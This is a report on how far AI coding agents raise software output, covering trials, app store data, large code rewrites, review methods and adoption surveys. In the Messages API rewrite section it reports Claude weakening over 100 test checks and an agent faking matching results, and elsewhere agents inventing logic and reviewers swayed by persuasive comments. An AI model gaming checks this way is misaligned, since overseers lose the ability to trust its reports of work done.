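The tools have also improved since. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits held steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The estimates end in early February 2026, too soon to show much effect from that year's stronger models. Epoch AI tracked 41 collaborators on OpenAI's Codex code until June 2026. The share of their working days with output worth at least 12 hours of effort rose from 7% in late 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI doesn't claim that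 AI caused the rise, and the figures cover only code, so they don't show whether releases also grew faster.

### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues based the estimate on autocomplete because it helps only with writing lines of code, so any gain at higher layers must have come from the extra lines. They started with the 228% gain in lines and applied their formula five times, once for each layer up to releases. They then found the elasticity and the weight on input from the layer below that best fit the measured gains. The table compares the measured gains with those calculated from the fitted values, 0.25 and 0.75, and with the results for Docker.

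| Output | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, fitted | Docker, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | Starting point | 183% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 23% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 12% |

The model fits well, but the low elasticity depends almost entirely on the drop from lines to files. When inputs are complements, the model implies that most of a large gain is lost at the first step and less at later steps. If the calculation starts from files instead of lines, an elasticity of 1, with a weight of about 0.65, fits the remaining steps just as well, and with that elasticity output has no ceiling.

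The gains from Docker shrink in much the same way, even though it writes no code for its users. Perhaps extra code is hard to turn into releases whatever its source, which would support the model. Or perhaps line counts jump whenever people are busy, for instance because they copy in whole libraries, in which case the first drop is weak evidence about human effort.

The formula predicted 21% more releases with supervised agents, and the measured increase was 20%, give or take about five points. An elasticity of 1 would have predicted 24%, which also fits the measurement. The measurements therefore support the claim that gains shrink before they reach users much better than they support a fixed ceiling on those gains.

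### Randomised trials

Trials avoid the problem of busy adopters by choosing at random who may use AI, or for which tasks. The largest trials tested autocomplete. Cui and colleagues ran three of them, with a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that developers with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks, and that less experienced developers gained more. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

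METR found that AI slowed experienced developers down. In early 2025, it recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and had them complete 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, as *IACDM* (2026) recounts.

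METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time per task:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the early-2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

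Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which are the ones where AI helps most. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

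METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates. The refusals suggest that developers valued the tools highly by late 2025. But the developers in the first trial had also believed AI was helping them, so developers' enthusiasm can't show how large the gain was.

### Gains inside a company

Most business software is private, so public GitHub projects and app stores reveal little about it. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used records from one large company, Microsoft, to study what happened when engineers started using Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that run from a text terminal. For engineers who used either tool in the second week of January 2026, they used non-users' records to estimate how many pull requests those engineers would have merged without the tools.

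Over the next four months the users merged 24% more pull requests than that, with a range of 15% to 34%. When the researchers treated October 2025 as the tools' arrival date, they found no effect, as they should have. A merged pull request has passed whatever review the team requires, so this gain remained after review, one of the supposed bottlenecks. The engineers had already used Copilot in their editors for years, so the gain was also on top of any from older AI tools.

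The gain in the Microsoft study is much smaller than the 65% rise in pull requests that Demirer and colleagues found for supervised agents. One likely reason is that the Microsoft study included only people who were already merging code regularly, and very active developers tend to gain least in percentage terms. Another likely reason is that the 65% figure, which comes from GitHub, counts every pull request a developer opens, including those never merged.

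Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used one on at least five days. But people probably use agents most in weeks when they have a lot of code to write, so the 24% is the better estimate. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. They found a larger gain for Copilot CLI than for Claude Code, and their survey of engineers didn't show why.

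Early gains can also fade. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects in which the boost from Cursor disappeared by the third month. At Microsoft the gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April. That difference could be due to chance, but four months of data are too few to rule out a slow decline.

The study didn't measure what the extra pull requests were worth or whether they made the code harder to maintain. If engineers split the same work into smaller pieces, or fixed things that had never bothered anyone, Microsoft's customers would notice less than a 24% improvement.

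### Faster work on less valuable tasks

People choose different tasks when AI makes some of them faster, and this can make AI seem more useful than it is. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for an interactive chart that would take 20 hours to build by hand. Using the agent takes one hour of the researcher's time, which is 20 times faster. But the researcher would never have spent 20 hours on the chart, and may value it at no more than two hours of other work.

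In *Formal Uplift*, a paper for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) distinguish three measures of the gain: how much faster people do the tasks they did before AI, how much faster they do the tasks they choose now, and how much more valuable their work has become. The gain in value lies between the other two. They use the term "Cadillac tasks" for luxuries like the chart, where speed rises far more than value.

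A large speedup can have a small overall effect when it applies to little of the work. METR (2026) considers an estimate that Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%. If such tasks make up 11% of all work and the elasticity of substitution is 1, total output rises by only about 17%. METR suspects that even this is too high, because people bring Claude the parts of a job where it saves the most time.

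METR asked about speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR (2026) suspects that even the value figures may be too high. Its own staff, who know how badly people judged their speed in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

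This gives another reason, besides slow human review, why code increased much more than releases. If developers use agents for charts, experiments and small conveniences, much of the extra code was never meant for release, and faster review wouldn't turn it into products.

### More apps, but no more use

App stores show whether new software finds users. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four app stores up to spring 2026, excluding those from the largest technology companies.

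| Store | New programs per month before | New programs per month in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025, after years of decline) | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 |
| SourceForge | No acceleration | No acceleration |

The timing of the increase in new software matches the spread of coding agents most closely at Apple. The number of new Chrome extensions was already rising in 2024, before agents were common. Extensions are small programs, so autocomplete and chatbots may have been enough to speed up their development.

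For every store except SourceForge, the researchers also measured how much each month's new programs were used in their first three months, counting ratings at Apple and downloads at Google and Chrome. Between 2024 and 2025, total use of new programs stayed roughly the same at Apple and Google and continued an earlier fall at Chrome. A larger share of new programs also had almost no users. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

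Two explanations fit these figures, and the data can't separate them. The extra apps may be poor, because agents let people publish programs they haven't tested or polished. Or they may be as good as earlier apps, but people have limited time to look for new ones, and search rankings and recommendations can promote only a few. In the second case, a better app could remain unknown for months.

Demirer and colleagues' further claim that the evidence rules out users having found apps that suited them better seems too strong. If Apple's store received 40,000 new apps a month when 21% of them reached 10 ratings, about 8,400 did so. With 100,000 new apps a month and a 14% share, 14,000 would. So more apps probably found a small audience, even though a larger share failed to. And a person who switches from a general budgeting app to one designed for freelancers may be better off even if they use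 apps no more than before.

Ratings and downloads are also crude measures of quality. An app that saves a doctor an hour a day counts the same as a game that someone deletes after a minute.

### Building instead of buying

Companies can also use agents to write programs for their own use, which never appear in a store. Malo and colleagues say such a company should compare the costs and risks of buying software with those of building it. Buying means paying for a subscription, connecting and administering the product, and risking dependence on the seller. A company that builds still has to pay for checking, maintenance and failures, even if the code is almost free.

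Suppose a department pays $12,000 a year for a screen recorder, or $36,000 over three years. An agent writes a replacement for $500. Staff who cost $80 an hour spend 60 hours checking it and two hours a week maintaining it over the same three years, which adds about $30,000. Building is still cheaper than buying, but a 5% chance of a failure that costs $150,000 adds an expected loss of $7,500 and makes buying cheaper. Getting the code for free would save only $500, so the decision depends on checking, maintenance and reliability.

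Malo and colleagues found that people are building a lot of new software. The number of new packages on crates.io, the public library for the programming language Rust, grew by 19% a year between the launch of ChatGPT and early 2025, and by 123% a year afterwards. They also searched broadly for free alternatives to 12 well-known commercial products and found 575 possible ones, a third of them created after February 2025.

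One example is the Craft suite, a set of 12 free programs meant to replace products such as Photoshop and Excel. Its developers and their agents produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, and people and automatic updaters downloaded its files more than 4 million times. But by the project's own assessment, the median program was 50% ready for real work. The suite was less than two weeks old at the time, so it shows how fast agents can produce a first version, but not how long it will take to finish the programs.

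There are fewer signs that customers have stopped buying. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped a purchase, but these purchases may have been small, and the survey didn't measure how much money the sellers lost. A 2026 Stack Overflow survey asked 13,338 developers what their in-house software was for. Of the developers, 77% wrote small scripts and 63% wrote internal tools for their team, but only 19% said they were replacing a paid product. Most of these programs are probably additions that no company would have bought, and they don't appear in app stores or sales figures.

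Sales of established products seem healthy too. Malo and colleagues tracked installations through Homebrew, a tool for installing programs on Macs. Yearly installations of Postman, which developers use to test connections between programs, more than doubled between 2019 and 2026. Its free rival Bruno reached 54% as many, so a free alternative can grow quickly without reducing installations of the paid product. Bruno is older than ChatGPT, so its success may owe little to agents.

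### What national statistics can show

The American national accounts support the same conclusion. According to official figures that Malo and colleagues compiled, software that firms wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% of private software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while ready-made software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. The remainder, software that outside developers write to order, therefore fell from 39.7% to 37.1%.

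If agents first replace small custom jobs, a decline would appear in that last category. The freelance marketplace Fiverr had 22% fewer active buyers in its latest reported quarter than a year earlier, and its managers partly blamed AI. But Fiverr sells many services besides programming, and a change of less than three points over three years could have other causes.

The figure for in-house software mainly reflects what developers earn, so it can't show whether firms are building more software. The figures also end in 2025, when many companies were only starting to use agents.

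Employment data show no sign of a sudden change either. American software publishers employed 653,000 people in August 2026, less than 2% below their peak in November 2022. That is consistent with no gain in productivity, or with a large gain that went into more and better software.

Productivity figures for the whole economy are too coarse to show how much AI-written code becomes software that people use. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so 30% more releases, each worth as much as before, would raise GDP by about 0.6%. Spread over two years, that would add 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. The two estimates of American productivity growth in 2025, 1.9% and 2.7%, differ by more than twice that amount, so they might not reveal whether such an increase had happened.

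A larger effect would have to come from the industries that use the new programs, and that could take years even if the programs are good. In the app store counts, people have three months to find a new program, but a company may need longer than that just to approve one.

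## Whether agents can take over review, testing and maintenance

Agents can already do most of the checking when an older version of a program shows the correct result, but they are less dependable when someone first has to decide what the result should be. Software companies do both kinds of work, so better agents will relieve human reviewers much sooner on some projects than on others.

### What review does besides finding mistakes

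A developer reviewing the code for the online shop's invoice download looks for mistakes and also asks whether the shop wanted the feature in this form. For example, a download button can work as programmed but wrongly give a former employee access to old invoices. Reading the change also teaches a second person how the code works, which matters if it breaks while its author is on holiday. By approving the change, the reviewer accepts part of the responsibility for it. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a survey of research on coding agents, adds agreement on design and ease of later maintenance to these purposes of review.

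Tests can take over the search for mistakes where someone has written down what the program should do, for example that customers must not see each other's invoices. But a test can't show whether the written requirement was what customers wanted, and seeing a test pass doesn't teach anyone how the code works.

A person can remain responsible for code while understanding little of it. *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* describes how Danjou, who can barely read Rust, moved a company's command-line tool to that language. A model wrote most of the new code, and reviewing it took a month. The company still answers for the tool but would probably need a model's help to repair it. OpenAI set a stricter standard at an event about large projects with Codex, telling engineers that people remain "fully accountable for every line that ships".

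### More code to check

Google's research programme DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. *Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, reports that heavier AI use was associated with both higher throughput (teams delivered changes faster) and more instability (releases failed or needed repair more often). The survey can't show that AI caused either. Companies in a hurry, for example, may both adopt more AI and have more failed releases.

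Baolin and Harvey also analysed comments that 1,110 Google engineers wrote in the third quarter of 2025. Engineers complained about the time they spent checking AI's work for all ten uses, from writing code to learning. An author could produce a huge change in minutes, but the reviewer still had to go through every line. The comments predate the much stronger agents of 2026, so the complaint about quality may be more outdated than the one about volume.

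CircleCI's workflow figures, which showed more activity overall but less on the median team's main branch, fit this pattern. CircleCI collected the data from its own customers, and it sells the build and test services that such a finding makes attractive. A few very active teams can also raise the total a lot while the typical team does no better.

Code review takes the author's time even when it goes smoothly. A Google study that Bhati cites found that authors spend about 60 minutes actively working on the average change between sending it for review and submitting it. An engineer whose agents prepared five such changes a day would spend about five hours getting them through review. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, which suggests that reviewers' workload grows too.

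Some of this work is avoidable. For ten months a team at Microsoft used GitHub's Copilot agent on the core of .NET, a software platform with more than 7 million active developers a month. The agent opened 878 pull requests and the team merged 535 of them, according to a summary on daily.dev, which also reports that the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it. Before the agent had proper setup instructions, reviewers spent much of their time on pull requests that would never be merged. The instructions raised its success rate from 42% to about 71%. The team accepted 85% of the agent's cleanups and removals but only 55% of its attempts to make the code faster.

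### Code that becomes harder to change

Extra code can also slow down later work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not, before and after adoption. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain did not last. This is the fading boost that Murphy-Hill and colleagues mention. Warnings from automatic code analysis, however, stayed about 30% higher, and code complexity stayed about 40% higher. Complexity here means roughly how many branches and nested conditions a reader has to keep track of. He and colleagues also found that projects slowed down as complexity and warnings increased.

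Coordination adds a smaller delay. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2026) used GitHub's records of Copilot use to compare projects with and without it. Copilot raised code contributions by about 6%, but the time needed to integrate code rose by about 8% because developers discussed the changes more. The projects still benefited overall. Both studies cover older tools, and this one mainly covers autocomplete, which adds far less code than an agent does.

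Agents may coordinate no better than people. In a test by Stanford and SAP that Bhati describes, two agents that shared a pair of coding tasks succeeded about 30% less often than one agent that did both. The paired agents communicated badly, broke commitments and misjudged what their partner would do.

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed another 80 for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* Many described "comprehension debt", which builds up when code is written faster than developers can understand it. One proposed remedy is to stop maintaining the code. The team would maintain the specification and tests instead, and agents would rewrite the program from them whenever it needed a large change. Complex code would then matter much less, provided the specification and tests covered everything users rely on.

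### Two large rewrites

Two projects in 2026 came close to that ideal. One involved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and that Claude Code is built on. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer and about 64 agents at a time ported 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for the port.

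One agent translated each file and two others looked for faults. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the translating agent's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Another agent then made the corrections. In one case the reviewers caught code that had compiled without errors but would have released the same memory twice, which can crash a program. When agents kept making the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

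Bun's tests were the main reason this worked. They are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against the old program and the new one. Bun reports more than 60,000 tests on Linux, containing nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

Sumner compared much of the old and new code side by side, but nobody could have read it all in 11 days. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines, and one person reading 400 lines an hour would need 1,950 hours to read them, or about a year of full-time work. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineer-years by hand, so requiring a person to read every line would have used up a large part of the saving. The model use cost about $165,000 at public prices.

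The port introduced 19 known regressions, where something that had worked stopped working. The team fixed all of them, and the new version also fixed 128 older bugs. But the 11 days cover only the time until the code joined the main branch. Claude Code began using the Rust version about five weeks later, on 17 June. Willison (2026), a software developer, examined a copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it used the Rust version. In July, Bun was still offering the new version to its other users only as a preview.

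GitHub took longer, about three and a half months, to move the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust, and it kept releasing throughout. Engineer's Codex (2026) reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that the work took around $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of time from Stephen Toub, the engineer who led it. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Toub (2026) concludes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents.

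GitHub advertised this migration as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, since teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs. The teammates didn't read all 800,000 lines either. The team moved one component at a time, in 128 pull requests according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), and published 135 releases along the way. Any mistake therefore reached users in a small change that the team could trace and reverse.

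### How much the old program helped

In both rewrites, people had already made nearly all the decisions about what the software should do. The old program reflected most of those decisions, and Bun's tests could automatically check whether the new code followed them. For new software, someone has to make those decisions first.

Even with an old program to compare against, a large set of tests can be misleading about whether its replacement works. Anthropic wanted to rewrite in Rust the Python service through which customers reach Claude. Claude wrote the first version of the core in about a week, according to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026). *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026) reports that in April this version passed about 98% of the tests but gave the same result as the old service on only about a quarter of real requests. While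 translating the tests, Claude had also weakened more than 100 checks, so they no longer reliably caught errors.

Compounding errors could explain the gap between 98% and a quarter. Suppose each request depends on 70 separate behaviours, and the new version gets each of them right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, only 24% of requests come out entirely right. Customers also rely on quirks that nobody thought to test.

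The engineers therefore sent real requests to both versions and compared the results at every step. Agents fixed the differences, and people checked each fix. One agent copied a missing description into the files just to make the results match, and a developer rejected the fix. Anthropic moved its public traffic to the new version in September, about five months after the April tests. The new service needs roughly 70% less processor time, which made the effort worthwhile, but the checking took around 20 times as long as writing the first version.

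An old program is little use for checking agents' reconstruction of it until somebody automates the comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how the developer Maurice Heumann used agents to reconstruct the source code of a 2009 video game. The first month's code was easy to read but wrong. Agents had invented some of the logic and omitted other parts, and the reviewing agent approved the code because it had no definition of an acceptable result. Heumann then had a script compare every function with the original game's machine code, and 83% of the functions now match exactly. Trying to fix the first month's code took longer than starting again would have.

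Cursor's experiment with a web browser comes closer to new development. Its agents wrote about 1.3 million lines in six days, though they also used existing components. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the browser could display Google's home page but had many bugs. A maintainer of Servo, an established browser engine, said the design could never support a real browser engine. Tests of individual pages would not have revealed this, because the problem was how the parts fitted together.

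### Work without an answer to compare

Most office work has no earlier result to check against, which makes it more like the browser than the ports. Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, and people graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard for employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, which are scored automatically.

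Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a weakness in a reviewer. Epoch AI's tasks are research and analysis, so the scores are weak evidence of how well agents review code, but both jobs involve judging whether work is good enough.

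### Four ways to reduce human review

Companies can relieve reviewers in several ways, and most combine more than one.

| Method | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger automated tests | Deciding and writing down what the program should do | The tests confirm the program's own mistakes |
| AI reviewers | Model use, and people's time on false alarms | The writer and the reviewer overlook the same thing |
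| Formal proof | Stating the required property exactly, and computing power | The proof covers too little, or the wrong property |
| Review graded by risk | Sorting the changes and watching them after release | A dangerous change looks harmless |

Stronger tests have the best record, as the rewrites show, but agents can't strengthen testing just by writing more tests. In an experiment Bhati describes, telling agents to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to whether they solved the task. At Meta, 57% of the tests an AI tool generated for Instagram passed reliably, and 25% covered code that earlier tests had missed. The tool automatically discarded the useless tests, and in wider use engineers accepted 73% of its recommendations.

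When an agent writes both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. If the agent assumes that invoices go back only one year, its test will confirm that the download contains one year of invoices. Random testing avoids part of this problem, because a crash is wrong whatever the specification. Bun's team continuously runs a program that feeds random input to the code. After 100 billion runs, it had led to around 15 pull requests, which Claude wrote and people reviewed. This kind of maintenance takes very little human work, but it only covers faults that a machine can recognise.

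AI reviewers are cheap and fast, and at Bun they found real faults before any test ran, but they may miss the same mistakes as the writer. If one reviewer catches 80% of mistakes and a second catches 80% of the rest, 4% get through, but if the second misses exactly what the first did, 20% get through. Bun's team reduced this risk by hiding the writer's reasoning from the reviewers, since that reasoning can sway a reviewer. In Heumann's project, the writing agents' comments justified their changes so persuasively that the reviewer accepted the changes, and deleting all comments from the code helped.

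GitHub found that better tools for exploring code at first made its AI reviewer worse, and it had to redesign the review process around the evidence in each pull request. Baolin and Harvey advise giving AI feedback to the author while the code is being written, so that mistakes are fixed before a human reviews it. This saves the reviewer time without relying on an agent to approve the code.

Formal proof offers much stronger assurance. An engineer states a property exactly, for example that a program never reads memory outside the area it was given, whatever the input. An agent writes a proof, and a small program checks every step, so no person has to read the proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed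 for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. Such work once took experts years, so almost nobody could afford it.

A proof covers only the property that someone stated. Claude could prove that the invoice page never shows one customer's bills to another, but the shop would still have to define "customer", including whether a former employee counts as one. Memory safety is a good place to start because it has the same definition in every program, while most business rules have to be worked out company by company.

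Grading changes by risk lets a company assign human reviewers where the other methods are weakest. Bhati suggests that a documentation fix should need very little checking, while a high-risk change might need several independent tests, approval from the team that owns the code and a trial release to a few users. In the earlier example, agents let a team code twenty features a week, but reviewers could check only six. If ten of the twenty are safe enough to merge on automatic checks alone, the team can ship sixteen a week. If one in 50 features merged this way causes an outage, the team will have an outage about every five weeks, which an online shop might accept but a hospital would not.

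The evidence for this method is mostly indirect. The .NET team's results show that an agent's success rate varies with the type of task, so sorting should help, but nobody has yet run a trial that compares graded with uniform review. Sorting is also difficult because the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger. One of Bun's regressions came from a single placeholder value that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of long filenames the program could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and large projects crashed when they reached the limit. A trial release would catch such a mistake only if it included a project large enough to reach that limit.

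## Whether workers and firms hold adoption back

Even agents that write and check code well add nothing at a company that doesn't use them. "Resistance" to AI often means one of four different obstacles, each of which should produce its own pattern in surveys.

| Obstacle | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Workers refuse the tools | Employers pay for tools that employees leave unused |
| Managers hesitate | Employees use AI while the company reports no use |
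| Security and purchasing checks take long | Firms plan to adopt AI but miss their dates |
| Skills or suitable data are missing | Firms consider AI and give up, or use it for only a few tasks |

Developers who refuse AI are now too few to explain much of the shortfall in software. Outside software companies, most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, mainly because they see no use for it or have nobody who knows how to apply it.

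### How many use AI, and how deeply

Published adoption rates range from under 20% to 90%, largely because surveys differ in their questions and respondents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a U.S. Census Bureau working paper, uses a representative survey of American businesses. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* gives the official European rate. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) describes the 2026 survey of 30,903 volunteers from 169 countries by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

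JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and weighted the answers to match the world's developer population. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports how many developers use agents, and its *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports how much of their code agents produce. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) instead searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents, such as instruction files or commits that list an agent as co-author.

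| Measure | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| European firms using AI | 2025 | 20% | data.europa.eu |
| GitHub projects with traces of agents | 21 February 2026 | 22% to 29% | Robbes and colleagues |
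| Developers using coding assistants or agents | June to August 2026 | 66% | Libnanews |
| Developers using agents at work every week | May to July 2026 | 90% | JetBrains |
| Developers using agents at work every day | May to July 2026 | 68% | JetBrains |

Measured AI adoption can depend heavily on how a survey words its question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated the employment-weighted rate under that question at 11% and concluded that demand looked weak. The new question also covers tasks such as drafting emails, and within weeks the rate under it was almost three times as high.

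The GitHub figure is probably too low, because developers can switch the traces off. It is also rising fast, and had reached an estimated 32% to 38% by the end of May. The gap between the two developer surveys may come from who answered. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), so its volunteers may not resemble developers in general.

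Most firms that use AI don't use it for much. Of the American users, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 companies in four countries. Of those companies, 69% used some form of AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and 89% of them had seen no effect on productivity between 2023 and 2025. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses used AI in August 2026, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations.

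Developers use AI far more heavily. They told JetBrains that agents wrote about 47% of their code in the previous month. About 31% were "agentic coders", who had agents write most of their code, and 23% still wrote roughly three quarters of theirs by hand.

Large firms appear to be ahead in using AI, but the comparison overstates their lead because they have many more teams that might use it. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against about 20% of all firms. If each ten-person team in a 250-person firm independently had a 15% chance of using AI, 98% of such firms would have at least one team that did. The surveyed share is far lower, so either central rules hold teams back, or whoever fills in the questionnaire doesn't know what every team is doing. Developers also report less widespread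 use in large organisations. In a later JetBrains report, 54% of those in small organisations but only 37% in large ones said that more than four fifths of their colleagues used AI tools, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026).

### Developers who refuse

Some developers still don't use AI. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 21.5% of respondents said they didn't, including 16.2% who had no plans to start. A year later the share was 17.2%, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, but the question had changed.

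Opinion about agents shifted much more. In mid-2025, 38% of respondents said they had no plans to adopt them (Shein, *Stack Overflow*, 2025). By April 2026, 37% of respondents to a shorter Stack Overflow survey were using agents at work every day, up from 14% a year earlier (*Agents on a leash*, Stack Overflow, 2026).

Refusal to use AI can't explain why AI users release so little extra software, because Demirer and colleagues studied developers who had already adopted the tools. Persuading the holdouts to adopt them would raise total output only modestly. Assume that the 23% who code mostly by hand each produce as much as other developers, and that agents would increase their merged pull requests by about 24%, as they did for Microsoft's engineers. Total merged work would then rise by about 5.5%, and releases probably by less. Some holdouts also have practical reasons for coding by hand,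 since hand-written code is most common in C and C++, which are often used for software that controls hardware.

Developers complain most often that they distrust AI, but surveys of this distrust are easy to misread. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, reported that 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, according to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026). Temporal (2026), which sells software for running agents, reported that 85.5% trusted agents' output at least somewhat. A developer who trusts agents somewhat belongs in both groups. Stack Overflow's 2026 results are more informative because they specify what developers trust AI to do. Nearly half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions.

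Distrust seems to affect where developers use AI more than whether they use it. In Sonar's survey of developers who had recently used AI at work, 88% used it for prototypes, 73% for software that customers use and 58% for critical services. This looks more like judgement about where AI is suitable than resistance to using it. Only 48% always checked AI-generated code before committing it, so for some teams carelessness may be a bigger problem than resistance.

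Fear of losing work is also common. In the State of Devs survey, described in *« C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs »* (2026), more than a quarter of respondents thought they would probably have to change career within five years for reasons beyond their control. The survey didn't measure whether this made them use AI less, and fear can also keep developers using it. Marc Backes, a software engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), finds coding with agents less fulfilling but keeps doing it for fear of being left behind.

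Workers have more reason to fear a reorganisation around AI than their own use of AI tools. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI. Cuts were more likely at firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations. After accounting for those two factors, workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no clear link with cuts. A developer could therefore reasonably welcome an AI agent but oppose the reorganisation that would let the company gain most from it, though none of these surveys measures how often this happens.

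Developers' attachment to their craft explains slow adoption less well than it used to. GitHub's *The new identity of a developer* reports that developers interviewed in 2023 were reluctant to hand over implementation because it was central to their identity. In 2026, 46% of developers felt less ownership of their code, but 55% felt more creative. Senior developers, who have spent longest on the craft, are more likely than juniors to have agents write over 80% of their code.

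Developers may also hold back because they will get the blame when an agent's code fails. Surveys rarely cover this directly, but in the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74% of business owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it. Their employees therefore can't know in advance who will be held responsible for a mistake.

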